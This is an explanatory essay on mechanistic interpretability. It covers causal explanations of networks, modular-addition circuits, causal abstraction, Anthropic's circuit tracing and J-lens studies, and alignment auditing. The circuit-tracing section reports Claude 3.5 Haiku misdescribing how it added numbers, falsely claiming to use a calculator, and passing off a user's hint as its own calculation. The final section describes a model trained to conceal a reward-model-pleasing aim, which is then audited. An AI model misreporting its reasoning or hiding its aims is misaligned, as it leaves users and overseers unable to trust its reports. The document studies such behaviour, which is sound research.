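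According to the post, none of this should be called "knowledge" either, since the speaker need not understand the rules at all. We can leave that question aside for a neural network because the claim about causes does not depend on it.

### Shared causes in a language model

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies Davies's account to language models. Her toy example is a network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin. In one version, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower passes through the same component before the network answers "Paris". In another, the network has memorised each sentence separately with its answer. Both versions may give the same answers, but altering the shared component changes every answer about the tower, while altering one memorised pair changes only that answer.

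Davies did not think that standard neural networks could meet his conditions. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so he saw no common property that could cause both to go through the same process. Budding replies that the activations need not be identical. Language models give similar vectors to words with similar meanings, and she argues that this is enough for similar processing.

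Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment on the language model GPT-J. Kevin Meng and colleagues changed weights in one feedforward layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, for example, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

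This fits a shared cause much better than a memorised list, but it is weaker evidence about where that cause is. Budding reports that when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place the search had picked out. An edit can therefore change the model's answer even if it is made away from the original cause. Budding also points out that the edits did not always carry over to paraphrases and sometimes altered other facts, perhaps because superposition makes several facts share the same units. She calls the evidence preliminary, and GPT-J was already an old model when she wrote.

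### A chip with every connection known

Researchers seldom know a language model's true causal chain, so they can't easily tell when an experiment has misled them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by experimenting on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on their work gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 GB of data per second, and was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

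A good explanation of this chip has several levels. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores). The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Computer science students learn this explanation in their degree. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone to the same explanation.

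They deleted the transistors one at a time and recorded which games still started. Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and deleting any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not to others. A transistor that mattered only to Donkey Kong would be part of something like an adder, which that game happens to need and the others do not, so its function is not specific to Donkey Kong.

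An earlier analysis of the wiring had sorted the transistors into types. Some of these made sense, such as a group that stores the chip's state from one clock tick to the next, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor. Jonas and Kording also examined when individual transistors switched on, how their activity varied together, the overall activity of whole regions, and which connections they could infer from activity alone. They found plenty of structure, much of it surprisingly similar to what neuroscientists find in brains, but they did not recover the levels of explanation that students learn.

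Jonas and Kording's deletions were a very coarse test, because whether a game starts depends on a great many operations. They think they would have learned more from deletions if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic. People who study neural networks can get closer to testing a single operation by choosing inputs that differ in only one respect, and they can copy activations between runs as well as delete them. The study shows that someone can know all the wiring, all the activity and the effect of deleting each transistor on its own, and still miss how a fairly orderly machine works, but it doesn't prove that interventions fail.

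### Adding on a clock face

Experiments have been more successful with networks that do only one simple task, such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They found that it arranged the numbers around circles and added them by combining angles.

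A twelve-hour dial is easier to follow. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. From these four numbers, the addition formulas of school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

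The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is 2 on the dial.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score almost as much, at 0.87. Adding the scores from a second dial, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap. The neighbours score −0.87 on that dial, so the right answer totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five such dials, each with its own frequency. Its performance collapsed when they removed these five frequencies, but not when they removed the others.

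They could also explain this network's grokking, its late improvement on new pairs. The network memorised the training pairs early on, and the dials then formed gradually while the memorised answers still affected the output. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly when training, which penalised large weights, removed most of what the network had memorised.

A network can also add correctly by another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found one in a transformer whose attention layer gave every token equal weight. This network also places numbers around a circle, but it uses the midpoint between the two being added. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°, halfway between 150° and 270°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint between 0 and 2 lies at 30°, which also doubles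 to 60°. All the pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, and the lines for the various sums cut the disc into slices, which is why the method is named after a pizza.

Unlike the clock method, the pizza method gets only a weak signal from a dial when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, and none when they are exactly opposite. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which has no direction. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close enough that their midpoint is near the centre. Using several dials usually makes up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one dial tend not to be on another. But the scores still depend on how far apart the two numbers are, unlike those of a pure clock network.

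So the two networks match in their final answers but differ in the scores behind them. Zhong and colleagues found that the width of the network and the strength of its attention affected which method training produced, and that some networks seemed to use several methods in parallel. McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and pizza methods are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. These findings need not conflict, because whether two networks do the same thing depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

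### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that draw the same picture but were produced in different ways. Each network takes the position of a dot and outputs its colour, so running it on every position gives a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the site produced new variations on the networks behind them. One series of choices led to a skull, which nobody had set out to draw. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make a second network of the same design draw the same skull.

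The two pictures are practically identical. Kumar and colleagues plotted the activation of each hidden unit at every position, producing a picture for each unit. In the Picbreeder network, many of these pictures are clean and symmetrical, and changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, they look like irregular patchwork, and changing a single weight tends to distort the skull in ways that don't correspond to its parts.

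This resembles the difference between Evans's two theories. The mouth has nearly a single cause in the Picbreeder network, while in the trained network it depends on many parts that do not change together. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. They suggest that large networks may have it too, and may be worse at generalising and learning new things as a result.

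That is still a hypothesis. The direct evidence comes from a few tiny networks that each draw one picture. A network trained to draw a single skull gains nothing from a weight that opens the skull's mouth. A large image model learns from many faces with their mouths open and shut, so it would probably benefit more from representing the mouth as a unit. The comparison does establish that a network's output can be correct at every dot without showing how the network will respond to changes inside it.

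### Matching an algorithm to a network

An intervention distinguished network A from network B, so perhaps enough interventions could identify the internal causal chain of any network. Researchers make this idea precise using causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations and making the corresponding changes to the variables always lead to matching outputs.

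In the usual test, the experimenter runs the network and the algorithm on one input, but sets one of the algorithm's variables and the corresponding activations to the values they have on a second input. If the mapping is right, the network and the algorithm should still give the same output. The proportion of these swaps for which they do is called interchange intervention accuracy.

One possible explanation of network A is the algorithm "either input is on, but not both". Under the mapping, "either" is true when h1 is above 0.5, "both" is true when h2 is above 0.5, and an output above 0.5 means yes. Copying h1 = 2 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) makes the network output 2 − 0 = 2, which is a yes. The algorithm also gives yes, because "either" is true and "both" is false. Every other swap gives a match too.

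An incorrect account of network A can fit its activations on all four inputs, so that only swaps reveal the mistake. Suppose someone claims that h1 stands for "exactly one input is on", which is true when h1 is 1 and false when it is 0 or 2, and that the answer is yes if exactly one input is on and "both" is false. This algorithm computes exclusive or correctly, though in a roundabout way. But if an experimenter takes h1 from (1, 1) and everything else from (0, 1), the algorithm gives no, while the network outputs 2. There are 16 ways to choose the two inputs when swapping h1, and the algorithm matches the network in 13 of them, so an experimenter who tried only a few swaps might easily miss the other three.

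Network B's algorithm fails more completely as an explanation of network A. The algorithm has one variable for "only x1 is on" and another for "only x2 is on", but network A's hidden layer has the same activations in both cases, so no mapping from that layer, however complicated, can distinguish them.

### More than one explanation passes

In a slightly larger network, more than one explanation passes the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or, then checked every candidate explanation, which is possible only with a very small network.

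Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies that researchers also use on large models. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs by itself and then work out what its units mean. This produced many perfect circuits, each with several consistent readings of its units. The other is to start with an algorithm and search the network for a place where it fits. They tried only two algorithms in this example, and both passed every swap, each in more than one place.

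Redundancy could account for some of the extra circuits. Suppose networks A and B run side by side on the same inputs, and a final step adds their outputs and answers yes if the total is above 0.5. If we delete either half, the other still gives all four answers correctly. Each half is therefore a perfect circuit, and the two use different algorithms. The combined network does the same job twice, so a description of only one half is incomplete.

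But redundancy of this kind does not explain why both algorithms passed the swap tests, because swaps in the combined network would show that an explanation based only on network A's half is incomplete. Suppose we run the combined network on (0, 1) and replace the values of both of network A's hidden units with their values from (0, 0). If network A's half were the whole explanation, the answer should change to no, but network B's half still contributes 1, so the answer remains yes. The case that Méloux and colleagues describe is more troubling because two different accounts of the internal causes passed this kind of test. However, a task with only four possible inputs puts few constraints on an explanation, and a richer task might rule out more explanations.

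Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the mapping between activations and variables can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A layer with thousands of activations normally satisfies this, but network A's hidden layer does not, which is why network B's algorithm could not be matched to it.

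For example, if every input has its own pattern of activations, the mapping can be a list that assigns to each pattern the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. For a swap, the list must also specify a pattern that leads the network to the output the algorithm requires, and such a pattern usually exists. The match is then perfect, but only because of how the list was constructed.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this in practice. Their task was to complete a sentence by naming the person who receives something from someone else. Language models with random weights cannot do this, but the researchers still found mappings for them with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Sparse autoencoders were already known to find plausible features in random networks, and this causal test had the same weakness, although it looks much stricter.

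### Which explanation to keep

One remedy is to limit the mappings. Many researchers allow only linear ones, which read a variable from directions in the space of activations and cannot contain a giant list. But a network may not represent its variables linearly. On the twelve-hour dial, 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both make 2, but the pizza method puts their midpoints at opposite points, 30° and 210°. Similarly, 2 + 2 and 8 + 8 both make 4, but their midpoints are at 60° and 240°. For any linear score, with or without an added constant, the average over two opposite points equals the score at the centre, so both pairs have the same average. No linear score for "the sum is 2" can therefore put 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both above 2 + 2 and 8 + 8, although the later steps of the network treat 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 alike.

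Perhaps the network has not computed the sum at that stage and does so only after the next ReLU, but then where the sum first appears depends on how much computation the mapping is allowed to do. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs some assumption about how networks encode information, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. Linearity is a sensible working rule, and I think it is better than no rule, but a network that fails the linear test may still be using the algorithm.

 

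Another requirement is that an explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find it. This test separates networks A and B on the input (0.5, 0.5), and Gao and colleagues applied it to their bracket circuit with very long lists. It also shows that an account of only one half of the combined network is incomplete. On the input (0.3, 0.1), network A's half gives 0.4 and network B's half gives 0.2. Either half alone would answer no, so an account of just one half would predict no. The total is 0.6, so the combined network answers yes.

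Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend studying behaviour more carefully for this reason, by collecting odd cases and patterns of failure that would be typical of one algorithm but not another. Low confidence about opposite numbers, for example, is typical of the pizza algorithm. But someone has to think of the revealing input first. And if two explanations agree about every possible input, as those of networks A and B do when the inputs are strictly on or off, researchers cannot choose between them by predicting outputs.

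Williams and colleagues also question whether there has to be one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without regarding any of these as the only real level. On this view, a division of the network is good if it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, and different purposes may call for different divisions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold instead that a network's learned structure contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

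The results on identifiability are a problem for both positions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a mapping to compare a step such as "either input is on" with a list of activations, and Sutter and colleagues were able to match any algorithm to any network through their choice of mapping. Williams and colleagues are right that "it counts the inputs" and "it checks for either but not both" can both be true of network A, since one is more detailed than the other. But Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed and still found explanations that conflicted about which parts of the network did what, and calling those explanations different perspectives does not remove the conflict.

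Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique, since one that predicts outputs or lets people control them may be good enough. Whether it is good enough depends on the property in question. Both accounts of the combined network imply that, with on/off inputs, switching x1 always reverses the answer, so a regulator who only needs to know whether the answer depends on x1 can accept either. An engineer who wants to delete half of the network to save memory, and then run it on inputs such as (0.3, 0.1), needs to know that both halves contribute to the output.

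## Observation of large language models: how much of the internal chain has been traced

Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate explanation because their network had only six hidden units. Nobody can do that with a commercial language model, so researchers usually pick one prompt and try to trace part of the causal chain behind one output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed attempts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

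### A stand-in that people can read

Circuit tracing begins with a second network called a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder is trained to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer in the calculation. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at passages that activate it.

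The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the feedforward layers, and its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half the cases.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement. Wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, they add the difference back as an "error node", a block of numbers that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns, which fix how much each token's stream takes from the others, from the original model's run. These corrections make the replacement's output on that prompt exactly match the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

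The correction makes the input to every feature a simple sum. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 from a Texas feature (its activation times a weight), 2 × 0.4 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.2 from an error node. The total is 2.5, of which the Texas feature contributed 1.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output.

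Such a graph holds for only one input, like the clerk's trace of network A. Even for a short prompt, it can have millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The result may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram of the groups.

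The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues test it by intervening on that model. They fix their labels and groups of features beforehand, then suppress a group and check whether later features and the output change as the diagram predicts. Two details weaken the test. The researchers usually push features to a negative multiple of their original value, which no feature would reach by itself. Their technique also holds everything before a chosen layer in place, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

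### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". As in Budding's Eiffel Tower example, the model could have reached the answer through a shared step (here, that Dallas is in Texas) or memorised it from similar sentences.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas group in the original model weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues directly suppressed the features for naming a capital,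 the model continued with something that was not a capital.

They also ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and found California features where the Texas ones had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is what we would expect if the model looks up the capital of whichever state is active, but not if it relies on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The experiment also worked with some places that are not American states, though it sometimes required a stronger intervention.

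The graph also contains the memorised link, in the form of direct connections from Dallas features to "Austin" that bypass Texas. The answer therefore has at least two causes, as if networks A and B were running side by side, and "It reasons in two steps" is true of this prompt but incomplete. Treating the Texas features as one group is also a convenient simplification. One of them responds to law and government in Texas, and its response to law plays no obvious part in naming a capital.

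### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The second case is addition. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95, and the graph shows two main parallel lines of calculation. One estimates the sum, with features for the approximate size of each number leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Combining the two results always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5.

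The network handles the final digits with what Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It needs an intermediate step like this for much the same reason that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive or. A feature that takes the two numbers directly as input adds one amount for the first number, another for the second, and a constant, and is active if the total is positive. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same sum as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, so if the first two are positive, at least one of the others must be too. Such a feature therefore cannot be active for every pair that makes 5 and for no other pair.

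Addition also allows an unusually thorough check on feature labels, one that isn't available for a feature that seems to concern harmful requests. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when working only from ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5".

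Interventions mostly confirmed the two lines. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the final-digit line and left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if the 6 had been a second 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so this account is incomplete.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The same internal step evidently serves many kinds of sum, which is the sort of shared cause that Davies's account requires.

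The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They recomputed the graph for this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

The answer was right, and the explanation described a correct method for adding the two numbers. Neither would have given a user reason to suspect that features for the approximate size of the sum, near 92, helped produce the answer. The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9, and some carrying may have happened in the part of the model that the graph does not capture. But even then, the explanation would have left out a cause that the experimenters found.

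Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because nothing in training required the model's explanations to agree with its calculations. The model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and it learned to do sums through whatever changes to the weights made its answers more accurate.

### When the written reasoning is accurate

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can match the internal calculation but do not always. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it used the square root of 64, and the graph showed this step. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

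In a third example, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out that the result was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result as if it had computed the cosine itself. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different result, the model's written reasoning changed to match it, whereas in the square-root problem the model still gave 8 after the same change.

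Anyone could use this last check, because it needs no access to the weights. But they would first have to suspect that the model was using the hint, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that they had a clear guess about these prompts before they looked. They also could not find out why the model used the hint.

### How much the graphs cover

By their own estimate, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of the successes, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

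In the stand-in for Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, averaged over the layers. People may not understand the other 78.3% either, because a feature can help to rebuild the activations well even if its label is wrong or too coarse. The missing fifth might also contain the step that decides the answer. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

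Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same disturbances to the corrected replacement and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a single link than for a long chain.

The largest omission is attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the more informative fact that attention picks out that word because it followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter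 B in the prompt and left out the step at which the model identified 1945 as the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for well-known names. Haiku may invent an answer because the "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active, and a graph of only active features cannot show that.

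Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed the first of these gaps in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Attention depends on how well information at the current token matches information at an earlier one, so it can be divided into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. Their method adds these pairs to the attribution graphs. The difficulty is the number of pairs. Two tokens with 235 active features each produce 55,225 pairs for just one of the many attention units in a layer.

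Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on that model. They can try the method on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a public software package that computes and displays the graphs and lets the user intervene. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire also made a separate attempt, described in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Such work can show that the method is usable on other models, but the claims about Dallas and 36+59 still rest on Anthropic's experiments alone.

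### Words in the middle layers

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of much newer models. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They examined which words an intermediate representation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, and did not try to trace the whole path to an answer.

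They use a table of slopes called a Jacobian. If h is a token's vector at some layer, the Jacobian records how much each number in the final layer's vector would change if each number in h changed slightly. The slopes depend on the text, so they average them over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation h by J and then applies the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. The lens needs only one table, J, for each layer, and it gives each token a direction in the space of activations.

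Averaging can hide an input's effect, as it would in network A. If the network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output rises with x1 at a slope of 1 when the inputs add up to less than 1, and falls at the same rate when they add up to more. The average slope over all inputs is zero, so a lens built from that average would give x1 no influence, although x1 affects the output almost everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one context, but this may remove anything whose effect changes sign with the context.

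For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activations alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the answer that fitted the new intermediate concept the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer, and that the swaps didn't work simply because the concept's direction already contained some of the answer, such as "8" in the spider direction.

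For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of its ranking at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. These results reveal more of the chain than anyone could get from the output, but they don't show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21. Researchers tried to explain that kind of step with circuit tracing for 36+59.

A word can also appear in the readings without causing the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readings in both cases, so someone who relied on them alone would have concluded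 that the word caused both outputs.

A model can also use information that does not appear in the readings. When the model only had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When it was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. Asking a model about a task can therefore put information into a reportable form that it did not have during the task, so the model's report does not necessarily come from the state the model used to do the task.

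Some reports do depend on internal states. The experimenters added the direction for "lightning" to the model's activations while it read a prompt about implanted thoughts, and the model then reported detecting lightning. Such reports were correct in a majority of trials. But this experiment tested whether the model could identify a concept, while the question about 36+59 asked which method had produced a number, so the result is no reason to expect the model to report its methods correctly.

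The lens does not capture most of what the model computes. At any layer, a few dozen of these directions can account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, either because nothing there is close to words or because the lens fails. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and other concepts may not show up at all. When the experimenters removed the ten strongest directions at each token, the model lost most of its ability to answer two-step questions but still classified text and extracted answers from passages about as well as before. Anthropic acknowledges in its own summary that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does.

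The small readable part still has more influence than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variation in this test, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the experimenters kept the J-space from changing in response. The share of variation a method covers, including the 21.7%, is therefore a poor measure of how much of the cause it has found.

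The word "workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Two of the scientists who developed that theory comment on the comparison in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the work was still changing while they wrote, partly because of their questions. They were invited commentators and did not independently repeat the experiments. J-lens readings for open models are publicly available, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* takes readers through a small example on one of them. It concludes that the results do not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences. The causal findings do not depend on whether it does.

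### How complete an explanation has to be

Researchers disagree about what goal these partial results serve. Lindsey and colleagues say they aim to reverse engineer how models work inside, so they can understand them better and judge whether they are fit for purpose. They want tools that assume as little as possible, because training may produce mechanisms that nobody would think to test for.

The best example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the researchers expected the model to improvise the second line and find a rhyme at the end. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, injecting a chosen word at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the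 time. The researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model failed to plan in the others or the transcoder missed it. Someone testing only the improvisation hypothesis could easily have overlooked the activity at the line break.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from complete reverse engineering as their main aim. They prefer to start with a specific AI safety problem, try simple methods first, and judge progress by tasks with measurable results. This approach is attractive because a task can expose a failure, while a diagram may look convincing even when it is wrong, as the well-labelled dictionaries for random networks showed.

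The obvious reply is that one has to know the purpose in advance. Lindsey and colleagues grant that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they expect that forming it will often be the hardest step. This is a good argument for exploration but a weaker one for completeness, because the J-lens also finds words that nobody was looking for, even though it isn't meant to account for the whole network.

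Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the bottom-up approach will succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems whose behaviour may not reduce to an account of their parts short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start with representations spread over many units and work downwards. Anthropic's findings give them some support. Lindsey and colleagues report that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, even for fairly simple prompts.

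That is a strong objection to the hope of one readable description of an entire model, but a much weaker one to explanations of particular properties. The engineers who verified the aircraft networks proved facts about all the inputs in a region without knowing what any unit stood for, and the swap from Texas to California is informative although most of Haiku remains unexplained. Working from the top down still requires causal tests, since the direction for "Spanish" was easy to find but made no difference to the model's Spanish prose.

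The three positions differ less on what current methods can do than on where those methods will lead. One well-tested example is enough to show that a model sometimes works backwards from a user's hint, but to show that it never pursues a hidden aim, researchers would need to know that nothing important lies in the error nodes, the attention patterns or the three quarters of prompts where the graphs gave no satisfying account. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

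## Audits and user studies: whether people can find a given property

When an investigation finds no hidden property, the result is more informative if such investigations rarely miss one. Researchers can't measure how often that happens on an ordinary commercial model, because they have no list of its hidden properties to check the findings against. Instead, they train a property into a model, give the model to people who don't know what the property is, and see who finds it with a fixed set of tools and a fixed amount of time. If opacity is relative to a person, a property and the available means, this is the most direct way to measure it.

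### The search for a hidden aim

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this kind, called an auditing game. They had trained a language model to please reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training) and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The game involved several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the aim by inspecting active features.

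Three of the four teams succeeded, but a sample of four is compatible with any success rate from about 30% to 95%. The same teams can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

Later in 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which a further check confirmed.

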